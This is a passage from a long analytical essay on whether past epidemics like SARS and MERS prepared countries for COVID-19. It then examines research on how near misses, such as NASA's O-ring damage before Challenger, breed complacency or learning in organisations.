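During the 2003 outbreak, Taiwan had to improvise a command centre, and it locked down hospitals because the virus was spreading inside them. Afterwards it created a permanent centre with staff from all the relevant ministries. It hired doctors to investigate outbreaks, began routine inspections of infection control in hospitals, and had emergency departments report their diagnoses automatically every day.

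Taiwan activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, the day before its first COVID-19 case. Stanford FSI's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command* counts at least 124 actions in the following weeks. For example, officials linked the national health insurance database to immigration records so doctors could see whether a patient had been to an affected area. On 31 January the government proposed building 60 production lines for face masks, and manufacturers assembled 92 within two months. From 6 February people could buy a ration of masks at 6,000 pharmacies by showing their insurance card.

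SARS had also made Taiwan more willing to act before it knew the facts. Chan Chang-chuan, a public health dean at National Taiwan University, told Taiwan Today that China had hidden the extent of SARS in 2003, so Taiwan was "highly suspicious" of China's COVID-19 data and acted early.

In Singapore, SARS was largely a hospital disease. *Epidemiological profiles of SARS-CoV and SARS-Cov-2 in Singapore* reports that about 41 percent of SARS patients worked in health care. The government then wrote a pandemic plan with a system of alert levels, which it first used in the 2009 influenza pandemic. In September 2019 it opened a National Centre for Infectious Diseases, whose screening centre was fully operational by 31 January 2020. Ministers had formed a joint task force before the first COVID-19 case, on 23 January. *Comprehensive Overview on Multiple Strategies Fighting COVID-19* reports that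 Singapore also set up more than 800 clinics to help with respiratory disease and increased its laboratory capacity to 2,200 tests a day.

Singapore's hospitals had clearly become better at protecting their staff. *A Risk-Based Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 88 health workers and support staff in Singapore caught COVID-19 between January and April 2020. A similar number of health workers had caught SARS, but there were 238 SARS patients and thousands of COVID-19 patients. Investigators also could not show that any of the 88 had caught the virus from a patient.

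Hong Kong set up a Centre for Health Protection in 2004 and built roughly 1,400 hospital beds for isolating infectious patients. But in early 2020, its residents often acted before their government did. In surveys by the University of Hong Kong, about three-quarters of adults were wearing masks in public in late January, and more than 97 percent were by mid-February. Thousands of hospital workers went on strike in early February to demand that the government close the border with mainland China.

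In 2015, South Korea's government refused for more than two weeks to say which hospitals had MERS patients, so people kept going to them. Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone locations and card payments, and required them to publish where patients had been. A new procedure also let the regulator approve test kits quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known COVID-19 cases, officials called test manufacturers to a meeting and promised them fast approval. The regulator approved the first kit on 4 February. Two weeks later, a large outbreak came to light at a church in Daegu, and by the end of the month laboratories could test more than 10,000 people a day.

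The United States confirmed its first case at about the same time as South Korea and also had an emergency procedure for approving tests. But the government's test kits were faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. *The Lost Weeks of COVID-19 Testing in the United States* (Peake, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2020) notes that the country was still rationing tests in early March and that no American city, county or state had a stay-at-home order by 13 March. South Korea was tracing contacts, isolating patients and restricting entry to businesses by the end of February. The two countries had similar legal powers to approve tests in an emergency, but South Korean officials had recently seen the harm that delay could do.

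The table shows official deaths per 100,000 people early in the pandemic and at the end of 2022. The later figures for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan come from *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024).

| Place | Deaths from SARS or MERS | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 by the end of June 2020 | By the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37 (SARS) | 0.03 | 66 |
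| Hong Kong | 299 (SARS) | 0.1 | about 160 |
| Singapore | 33 (SARS) | 0.5 | 30 |
| South Korea | 38 (MERS) | 0.5 | 62 |
| Japan | none | 0.8 | 45 |
| Canada | 43 (SARS) | 23 | about 130 |
| United Kingdom | almost none | about 65 | about 300 |

Official counts miss some deaths. Singapore recorded 1,711 by the end of 2022, but its health minister told parliament that, by his ministry's estimate, the pandemic had caused another 2,000 (Ong, 2023, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*). Still, differences in counting are far too small to explain the gaps in the first half of 2020.

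### Did places that remembered SARS react faster?

Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, looked for an effect of SARS across the world. They began with Google searches between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no COVID-19 cases. Google scores each place from 0 to 100 by the share of its searches that used a particular word. Outside mainland China, the average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Places that had SARS cases in 2003 scored 5.8 points higher than others, and places that had SARS deaths scored 14.4 points higher, after controlling for population, wealth, trade with China and current COVID-19 cases. Searches for "coronavirus" showed the same pattern.

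The researchers then followed 142 countries and territories from the day of each one's first case until its government took a given step, such as closing all schools. They used a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event is on a given day if it has not happened yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁C + β₂CD + β₃D + controls)

Here h(t) is the rate at which governments take the step on day t, and h₀(t) is the baseline rate. C is the logarithm of one plus the number of confirmed cases, and D is 1 if the country had SARS deaths and 0 otherwise. If β₂ is positive, governments of countries that had SARS deaths reacted more strongly to the same growth in cases.

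For school closures, β₁ was 0.60 and β₂ was 0.74. Each doubling of cases therefore raised the daily rate of closing schools by about 50 percent in countries without SARS deaths and by about 150 percent in countries with them. For workplaces, the figures were about 25 percent and 150 percent. β₂ was also positive for the other four measures in the study, which covered public events, gatherings, movement within the country and international travel. The effect was mostly weaker when the comparison was based on any SARS cases rather than deaths.

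*Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021), the published version, adds that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with distancing rules, and that early attention to the virus in those countries was associated with larger falls in share prices. Compliance could matter as much as speed, because an early order does little if people ignore it.

These results fit what happened in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Only ten places outside mainland China had any SARS deaths, and five of those had just one or two. Ru and colleagues still found the pattern when they excluded Asia, but that left only Canada, France and South Africa with SARS deaths, and the last two had one each. A single death in 2003 is unlikely to have shaped the French government's response seventeen years later.

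The study also counted only the strictest form of each measure, such as closing every school in the country. Taiwan delayed the start of the school term and never had a national lockdown, because its early checks and quarantines kept the virus out. Data like these could therefore make Taiwan look slow to respond, although its early response was one of the most effective.

Ru and colleagues also compared countries' outcomes from 11 March to 11 May 2020. Countries with SARS deaths had 59 percent fewer confirmed cases per person than other countries, and about 25 percent fewer deaths per confirmed case. They call this evidence suggestive. Both figures depend heavily on how many people each country tested.

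### What else could explain the low death rates?

Taiwan and Singapore are islands, and hardly anyone crosses South Korea's land border, so all three could control who came in. New Zealand and Australia did the same and also had very few deaths in 2020, although SARS had killed nobody in either country. But Taiwan's location was also a disadvantage, because it lies 81 miles from the Chinese coast and had 2.71 million visitors from the mainland in 2019. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) says that people had expected Taiwan to have the second-highest number of cases in the world. Being an island also did not ensure that a country would close its borders, since Britain kept its own open.

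These places also had capable governments and good health systems before SARS. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* recounts that Taiwan passed its communicable disease law and created its disease control agency in 1999. Its national health insurance is even older. SARS led Taiwan to improve this system, but a poorer or less organised country might have learned the same lessons and been unable to use them.

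Lin and Meissner (2020), in *A Note on Long-Run Persistence of Public Health Outcomes in Pandemics*, found signs of both learning and lasting advantages. Across 22 countries, COVID-19 deaths grew faster in the five weeks after the first death where the 1918 influenza had killed a larger share of the population. No official in 2020 had managed the 1918 pandemic, so the link suggests that lasting features of these countries, such as public trust in experts, affect how they fare. American banks showed similar persistence between the crises of 1998 and 2008.

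But the opposite was true of SARS. Countries where it had killed more people had slower growth in COVID-19 deaths, even when Lin and Meissner controlled for region, individualism and a Confucian tradition. They read this as evidence that countries learned from the more recent outbreak. With only 22 countries, and with SARS concentrated in a few neighbouring places, a statistical analysis can't separate the effect of remembering SARS from the effects of everything else these places share.

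Japan is the best reason to doubt that SARS prepared East Asia for COVID-19. It had no SARS or MERS outbreak, yet by the end of 2022 its COVID-19 death rate was lower than Taiwan's or South Korea's, even though it has one of the oldest populations in the world. People in Japan already commonly wore masks for colds and hay fever, and local health centres had experience tracing contacts. Fernández-Villaverde (2020) makes a similar point about Germany and Norway, which also did well in the first months without direct experience of SARS or MERS, although Germany later lost much of its advantage.

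So a country could do well without having experienced SARS, but SARS may still have helped the countries that had. The best evidence comes from specific tools that governments created after earlier outbreaks. South Korea changed its law on emergency tests because of MERS and used that law within weeks in 2020. Taiwan set up its command centre in response to the confusion of 2003. The earlier outbreaks very probably made these governments faster, and speed mattered greatly when cases were doubling every few days. It is much less clear how many lives were saved because of SARS rather than because of border controls, masks and good administration.

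### China reported no faster, and Canada prepared its hospitals

Mainland China had more SARS deaths than anywhere else and made large reforms afterwards. In 2003 its hospitals filled in reporting cards by hand and sent them by post or fax. The government replaced this process with an electronic system that let hospitals report directly to the national authorities.

In *Initial Public-Health Emergency Response to SARS and COVID-19 Pandemics in Mainland China*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared how long each step of the response took in the two outbreaks, counting the first identified case as day 1.

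| Step | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital reports to the local authorities | day 19 | day 19 |
| China's disease control agency isolates and sequences the virus | day 118 | day 31 |
| The national government begins emergency measures | day 127 | day 44 |

Science had improved enormously since SARS, but reporting had not improved at all. The lack of improvement in reporting partly reflects the choice of starting date, because Zhu and colleagues started the SARS count a month after the earliest known patient fell ill. Counting from that patient would make the SARS response look even slower. But even on a generous reading, the new system achieved little, because the hospital that raised the alarm in 2019 did so by telling the local disease control office.

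The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan had not entered cases in the national system, and had instead deferred to local health officials, who did not want to send bad news to Beijing. On 30 December the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private message about a SARS-like illness, and the police later reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The national government was also slow to tell the public. According to an Associated Press investigation, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was severe. The public learned only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

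SARS improved China's response to outbreaks more than its officials' willingness to hear about them. China had built a fast way for doctors to report an outbreak, but it had not made reporting safe for them. American pilots began to report mistakes in large numbers only after NASA could protect them from punishment. Once China's leadership decided to act on COVID-19, it acted on an enormous scale and stopped the outbreak within about two months.

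After SARS, an official committee in Canada found that no Toronto hospital had made infectious disease a priority when the virus arrived. The federal government created a Public Health Agency in 2004, and Ontario later set up its own. Hospitals trained their staff to use protective equipment and kept up stricter precautions for patients with respiratory symptoms. A hospital infection specialist told Think Global Health that everyone in the system remembers SARS.

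The hospitals were ready, and many of the extra beds they prepared stayed empty. But four in five of Canada's early deaths were linked to care homes for older people. Conditions there became so bad that Ontario and Quebec called in the army, which found residents without regular meals and staff without protection. Ashleigh Tuite, an epidemiologist at the University of Toronto, thought the focus on hospitals may have come from the experience of SARS.

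Some of what Canada had built after SARS had also decayed. The national emergency stockpile held millions of items of protective equipment, but many had expired, and the stockpile had last been audited ten years earlier. Ontario's computer system for tracking disease dated from 2004 and could not keep up with COVID-19. Laboratories still sent results to local health units by fax. In 2021 Canada's auditor general found that the Public Health Agency had left known problems with data sharing unsolved for years, and that its early-warning network had not issued an alert about the new virus.

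Canada still finished with less than half the death rate of the United States, and David Naylor, who led the SARS committee, said the lessons of 2003 had helped. A careful inquiry had given Canada good recommendations, but much of the benefit depended on maintenance, which the inquiry could not make later governments fund.

### The pandemic that Britain expected

For most of Europe and North America, the most recent pandemic before COVID-19 was the influenza of 2009, often called swine flu. It spread worldwide but was mild for most people. It killed 457 people in Britain, where planners had feared tens of thousands of deaths.

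The mild 2009 pandemic left some governments less prepared, because it used up equipment and made it harder to argue for buying more. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million, and critics accused the health minister of wasting public money. The country had more than a billion masks in its stockpile at the time, but after years of cuts and expired stock, it had about 117 million surgical masks left by early 2020. The United States gave out most of the high-filtration masks in its national stockpile in 2009 and never fully replaced them.

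Britain's larger problem was that its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, was about influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so the government planned to treat the sick, manage the dead and wait for a vaccine. Britain therefore had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale, and ministers had given little thought to lockdowns before they ordered one.

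Taiwan had learned from SARS that a new coronavirus was a serious danger. Britain had only four cases and no deaths, which supported its planners' belief that specialist hospitals could contain such a virus. They put new diseases other than influenza in a separate category and assumed that outbreaks of them would stay small. In its 2017 register of national risks, the government expected such an outbreak to cause up to 100 deaths.

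British health officials did rehearse for an outbreak of MERS in Britain, in Exercise Alice in February 2016. They recommended studying how South Korea had dealt with the disease and working out options for quarantine. After Exercise Cygnus, a much larger influenza rehearsal later that year, officials concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, according to the National Audit Office.

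South Korean officials also held an exercise on 17 December 2019. Reuters later reported that they imagined a family returning from China with pneumonia caused by an unknown coronavirus, and worked on how to test for it. The scenario resembled Exercise Alice's, but the South Korean officials had lived through MERS, had new legal powers and could use the results almost at once.

Whether a plan was written for influenza or SARS does not fully explain how well it worked. *Pandemic Preparedness in Singapore* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2020) points out that the plan Singapore wrote after SARS was officially an influenza plan. But it included border checks, tracing and isolation, so it was useful against other diseases. Britain's plan left these out because its writers thought containment was hopeless.

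The UK inquiry had the advantage of hindsight. It was sensible to prepare for another influenza pandemic, and still is, and influenza does spread too fast for contact tracing to stop it for long. The inquiry's stronger criticism was that the same small group of officials and advisers had agreed on one scenario for years without anyone challenging it. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad still believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

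### Where the experience of SARS misled people

People with SARS were most infectious after they had been ill for several days, and by then many were in hospital. Health workers could usually find them by checking for fever, then isolate them before they infected many others. People with COVID-19 often pass on the virus before they feel ill, and some never have symptoms.

This made part of the equipment from 2003 much less useful. *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* notes that every airport in Taiwan had used infrared cameras since 2004 to find passengers with a fever. These cameras cannot detect an infected passenger who feels well. From March 2020, Taiwan avoided the worst of this problem by quarantining all arrivals for 14 days, whether or not they had symptoms.

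Until early April 2020, Singapore's government told healthy people that they did not need to wear a mask. It also relied mainly on tracing the contacts of known patients, which worked well at first, with only two deaths before April. But about 323,000 migrant workers, mostly in construction, lived in dormitories where many men shared a room, a kitchen and a bathroom. Contact tracers could not keep up with a virus that spread without noticeable symptoms among people living so close together.

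On 7 April 2020, Singapore closed most workplaces and confined workers living in dormitories to their buildings, some of them for months. By the end of the year, tests showed that almost half of these workers had caught the virus. Very few died, mainly because most were young and healthy. In its review, the government admitted that its early precautions in the dormitories had been insufficient. The opposition politician Leon Perera welcomed this admission in *On the COVID White Paper*.

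The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore to Set Up Dedicated Center for Public Health* says the review traced many of Singapore's mistakes, including the misjudgement about the dormitories, to treating COVID-19 like SARS. In *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, Ong (2024) said that governments tend to fight the last war, and that many in East Asia had based their response on a disease they could snuff out. Leonard and Howitt's warning about practised routines applies here, since Singapore's tracers were very good at a method that was no longer enough.

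Even so, Singapore recognised the problem within weeks, and its hospitals coped. It also used the time gained through containment to vaccinate a larger share of its people than almost any other country before letting the virus spread. Teo (2023), in *Vaccination kept Singapore's Covid-19 death rate low*, reports that less than 0.1 percent of Singapore's known patients died.

Hong Kong had the same opportunity and wasted much of it. During two years of strict border controls and quarantine, 213 people there died of COVID-19. Vaccines were free and available throughout 2021, but at the start of 2022 only about one in five people over 80 had received two doses. Many older people, and some of their doctors, worried more about side effects than about a virus that was hardly circulating. The highly infectious Omicron variant then got through and killed more than 9,000 people in about four months,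 most of them old and unvaccinated. For a time, Hong Kong's daily death rate was among the highest any place had recorded in the pandemic.

This is the clearest case of false confidence among the four. Residents had good reason to trust the measures that had protected them, but that trust made vaccination seem less urgent. The 2003 SARS outbreak had not exposed this problem, because the disease disappeared within months, before anyone had a vaccine, and nobody had to decide how to end containment.

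Taiwan had a milder form of the same problem. When an outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1 percent of its people had received a vaccine. Taiwan controlled the outbreak, but more than 800 people died. In 2022 it began to let the virus spread. Hsieh and colleagues attribute much of the death toll that followed to the lack of a clear plan for this change and the vulnerability of older people. Taiwan's death rate still ended at about a fifth of Britain's, largely because most people in Taiwan caught the virus after being vaccinated.

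### Has the capacity lasted?

Since 2022 governments have again had to pay for equipment and staff that they may not need for years. Singapore has done the most to maintain its capacity. In April 2025 it opened a Communicable Diseases Agency to combine work previously split among the health ministry and other bodies. Asia News Network's *Changed forever by one pandemic, is Singapore ready for the next?* also describes efforts to treat more patients at home and give family doctors a larger role. But the dormitories are changing slowly. New ones have had to meet stricter limits on crowding since 2021, while many older ones have until 2030 to reach an interim standard.

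South Korea turned its disease control centre into a more independent agency in 2020. In February 2024, however, thousands of trainee doctors walked out of its hospitals over a plan to admit more medical students, and most did not return until September 2025. If a new epidemic had begun in those months, the country would have had its legal powers and tests in place but far fewer doctors on the wards.

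Britain held a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus in the autumn of 2025, using a fictional enterovirus rather than influenza. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to further negotiation. The United States did not join the agreement, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

China revised its infectious disease law in 2025. Under the new version, a person who reports a suspected outbreak should not face punishment if it turns out to be a false alarm. This protection addresses the failure in Wuhan more directly than another reporting system would, but it will help only if doctors believe that local officials will respect it.

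## Why do near misses sometimes reassure people instead of warning them?

Protecting people who report a danger helps the warning reach someone who can act on it, but that person still has to decide what it means. A near miss can support either alarm or reassurance. After the 1999 flood at Le Blayais, engineers could correctly conclude that the sea walls were too low, or that the reactors could stay cool even when water came over the walls.

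Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to weigh the two. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a plant's valves have a bad design. If the design is sound, a valve sticks in 1 run out of 100, and 1 in 100 of those failures ends in disaster. If the design is bad, a valve sticks in 1 run out of 5, and 1 in 5 of those failures ends in disaster. Now a valve sticks and no disaster follows. Her new belief should be:

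P(bad | evidence) = 0.1 × P(evidence | bad) / [0.1 × P(evidence | bad) + 0.9 × P(evidence | sound)]

The answer depends on what she counts as the evidence.

| What she counts | Probability if the design is sound | Probability if it is bad | Her new belief that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve stuck and no disaster followed | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 64% |
| No disaster followed | 0.9999 | 0.96 | 9.6% |
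| No disaster followed, given that a valve had stuck | 0.99 | 0.80 | 8.2% |

The full evidence should alarm her, because a bad design is about sixteen times as likely as a sound one to produce it. But the same run slightly reassures her if she looks only at the outcome, or if she has come to regard sticking valves as normal and so learns only from the plant's survival. After ten such runs, the full evidence would make her practically certain that the design was bad, while survival alone would reduce her suspicion from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

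Surviving a near miss is evidence that the last safeguard works. An engineer who counts that evidence is mistaken only if she ignores how often she has needed the safeguard.

### People judge a near miss by how it ended

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome varied. In one version the spacecraft worked, in another it was lost because of a design fault, and in a third it had the fault but kept working only because the sun happened to be in the right position. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly above the manager whose mission failed.

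A second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Students operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive through a dust storm, which could damage the wheels, or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures. Only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses in earlier storms, and that group was more willing to drive.

Safe journeys through past storms are some evidence that storms are less dangerous than they seem, so driving on could have been sensible. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculate that the feeling comes from association with past outcomes, whereas people calculate probabilities by following rules. If so, giving people an accurate probability may not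 be enough to change their decision.

These results also matter for the argument about moral hazard after the 1998 hedge fund rescue, because near misses made participants bolder even though none of them could expect a rescue.

Near misses do not always reassure people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make decisions about several hazards, including an approaching hurricane and a storm that threatened an oil rig. They distinguish *resilient* near misses, which people see as disasters that did not happen, from *vulnerable* near misses, which people see as disasters that almost happened. People take fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, while a vulnerable one counteracts the reassurance and makes them more likely to protect themselves. The same event can be either, depending on what people notice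 or are told about it.

A later experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), separated the effects more clearly. It presented people with a hurricane threat and told some nothing about earlier storms, some about a near miss that had done no harm, and some about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Those told about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They had also become more optimistic in general, although their appetite for risk was the same as everyone else's.

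People who heard about a harmless near miss were less cautious than if they had heard nothing. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, adds in AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace health specialists, that a vulnerable near miss, one that shows how close disaster came, leaves people about as cautious as having no information. If so, pointing out how close a disaster came may only undo the reassurance that a harmless near miss gives.

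Expertise does not remove the effect. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of floods and hurricanes in which professional risk experts, like the general public, became less careful after a near miss. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that helped predict how a person would react to a near miss in a fictional disaster. Two competent reviewers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same report, which supports INPO's rule that a second person must agree before anyone dismisses an event at a nuclear plant.

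### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to reach the rings. Crews recovered the boosters from the sea after a flight, so engineers could take the joints apart and check whether gas had reached the rings.

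In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan used NASA's documents to trace how the agency and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, dealt with the damage they found.

| Launch | What the engineers found | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first, or primary, ring | Tests showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches |
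| February 1984 | Erosion in more than one joint | The most they expected was 0.090 inches, so the risk was acceptable |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past primary rings | The next flight might do the same, but this was acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had failed to seal, and gas had damaged the second ring behind it | NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction before every flight |

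Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe return became part of the evidence for accepting the next flight. The standard moved from no damage to a little damage, then to damage the second ring could contain. This is the normalisation of deviance that the NTSB later saw at Reagan airport.

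The engineers studied the erosion carefully. They measured it, cut pieces out of test rings to find out how much a ring could lose, and presented the results at formal reviews. No step in the process was much larger than the one before it. Vaughan argues that the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules, which made the process hard for those involved to notice.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to NASA treating the gap between the observed erosion and the erosion that would break the seal as a safety margin. He pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion meant that something was wrong with the design and that nobody fully understood it. In terms of the valve example, NASA was drawing lessons from each safe return but no longer from the damage.

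Not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and the loss of human life. The company set up a team to improve the joint, while NASA kept flying with the old one. The FAA made a similar choice in 2018, when it let the 737 MAX fly while Boeing worked on the plane's software.

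On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning, Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended waiting. They argued that cold rubber would seal slowly and that NASA should not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also blown past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A joint in one of the boosters leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

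The argument that night had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Including the undamaged flights makes the link between cold and damage much clearer. Rings in this kind of joint were damaged on all four launches where they were colder than 65°F, and on only three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA had the data to see its near misses as signs of vulnerability, but the people in the meeting had not put the data together.

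NASA repeated the pattern with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank, which regularly came off during launch. In October 2002 a piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters without doing serious harm. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing another seven people. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes the earlier foam losses as near misses that luck had turned into successes. The official investigation blamed the failure to recognise them on NASA's safety climate, in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. NASA had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but it still treated repeated damage as routine.

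### Chief executives who grew up with disasters

Experience of real disasters seems to have a similar effect when the harm is limited. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) studied whether chief executives of American companies took more risk if they had lived near natural disasters as children. They identified when and where 1,508 American-born chief executives were born, then used a database of hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and other disasters to count the deaths in each executive's birth county, relative to its population, when the executive was between 5 and 15 years old.

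Companies whose chief executive had grown up around a moderate number of disaster deaths had a leverage ratio 3.4 percent higher than companies whose chief executive had experienced no fatal disaster. When the number of deaths had been extreme, the ratio was 3.7 percent lower. Executives with moderate exposure also held less cash and bought more companies, while those with extreme exposure did the opposite.

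The first group's companies were more likely to go bankrupt, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. This fits better with the interpretation Bernile and colleagues prefer, that a disaster without extreme consequences makes people less sensitive to what can go wrong, than with the idea that living through a disaster taught the group to handle risk well.

The researchers had to infer each executive's experience from the place of birth, and some executives must have moved away. The pattern held among executives whose social security records suggested they had stayed in the same state. It disappeared when the researchers assigned birthplaces at random, as it should if the real birthplaces matter. They also controlled for how dangerous each county was from 1900 to 2010, so the result does not simply reflect growing up somewhere with many tornadoes.

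Showing that the executives caused the difference is harder, because a board that wants to take more risk may choose a bolder person to run the company. Bernile and colleagues found that policies shifted with the chief executive in a small set of cases where the company did not control the timing of the change, but they accept that boards may have picked the new person because they wanted that shift. Before excluding chief executives born abroad, they had reliable birth details for only 2,102 of the 6,804 in their source.

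This evidence concerns people who were children at the time, so we can't directly infer from it how a health ministry will react to an outbreak. But it does give a reason to doubt that every experience of danger makes people more careful, since a moderate experience may make them less careful. The record of pandemics is somewhat similar. SARS and MERS frightened governments in East Asia into building new systems, while the mild influenza of 2009 left France and the United States with smaller stockpiles.

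### Organisations that did learn

The evidence that failure improves organisations comes from records of what they actually did, which is an advantage over experiments with fictional storms. Madsen and Desai's study of orbital launches found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and more from large failures than from small ones. What they learned from success also faded faster than what they learned from failure.

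A failed launch forces people to respond. After Challenger, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months, and it used that time to redesign the joint that had been eroding since 1981. The earlier damage had not forced NASA to stop flying and redesign the joint, because the shuttle had returned and the next launch was already on the schedule.

Some evidence suggests that near misses can also serve as warnings. In *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, Kim and Miner (2007) studied whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks had failed, or had come close to collapse and recovered. Both kinds of experience appeared to help, although how much depended on where the trouble had occurred and how similar the banks were.

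The result for near-failures is better evidence that other bankers learned something than the result for failures. When a bank fails, the surviving banks might benefit partly from having fewer competitors, but a bank that nearly fails and recovers still competes with them.

Kim and Miner found that banks could learn from each other's near-failures, while Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the banks that suffered most in 1998 suffered again in 2008. Both findings can hold because the first study measured whether banks avoided failure in general, and the second compared how badly the same banks did in two market-wide crises. A bank can learn from a neighbour to stop making a particular type of bad loan and still depend on short-term funding that disappears in a panic. Insiders at a bank that recovered may also credit their own skill, while rivals have less reason to flatter them and can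 concentrate on how the bank got into trouble.

### How far the experiments apply to institutions

The two bodies of research disagree less than they seem to. Researchers find that people learn when the harm, or the threat of it, is plain, and become complacent when they can mistake luck for safety. In the 2008 experiments, people judged failure harshly but went wrong when luck hid it. The organisations Madsen and Desai studied learned from launches that had visibly failed. A bank's near collapse is also alarming, even if the bank recovers, so other bankers could easily see it as a disaster that almost happened. Airlines likewise improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

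Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen make a similar distinction for managers in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. A narrow escape, such as a firefighter leaving a building moments before it collapses, shakes people, and they look for lessons. They pay much less attention to the far more common small failures in daily work that cause no immediate harm.

This makes the experiments relevant to institutions, but they leave out much of what institutions do. Participants read a short description, decide alone and face no consequences, whereas an institution can investigate for months, hear from people who disagree and run its own tests. The researchers also defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. In many real incidents, competence also plays a part, so some of the resulting confidence can be justified, as it was after the Browns Ferry fire.

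People outside the laboratory do not always become complacent, either. In 1996 many South Carolina residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast. In *Close encounters*, Dillon recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one, because the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. However, those residents had taken precautions before the storm missed them, which is different from doing nothing and escaping harm.

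Dillon also says researchers still need to study how near misses affect groups, and asks whose view would prevail if some members had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. Challenger is one discouraging example, because the engineers who saw the danger failed to persuade managers who could point to 24 safe shuttle flights and a series of official decisions that the damage was acceptable. NASA's reviews could have corrected an individual's false sense of safety, but they turned it into a numerical standard, 0.095 inches, that the engineers had to argue against.

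## When does experience with small events carry over to large ones?

After earlier shuttle flights, NASA's engineers measured damage in the same kind of joint that later leaked and destroyed Challenger, so redesigning the joint in 1981 would probably have prevented the disaster. Most organisations have to learn from incidents less closely related to the disaster they fear. A factory that records every cut and twisted ankle may learn a lot about cuts and falls without learning anything about a tank that could explode.

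### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry, concluded from insurance records that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers still use this ratio, which people usually draw as a triangle with the serious injury at the top. Heinrich also argued that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If so, a company can prevent deaths by studying minor accidents, which are far more common.

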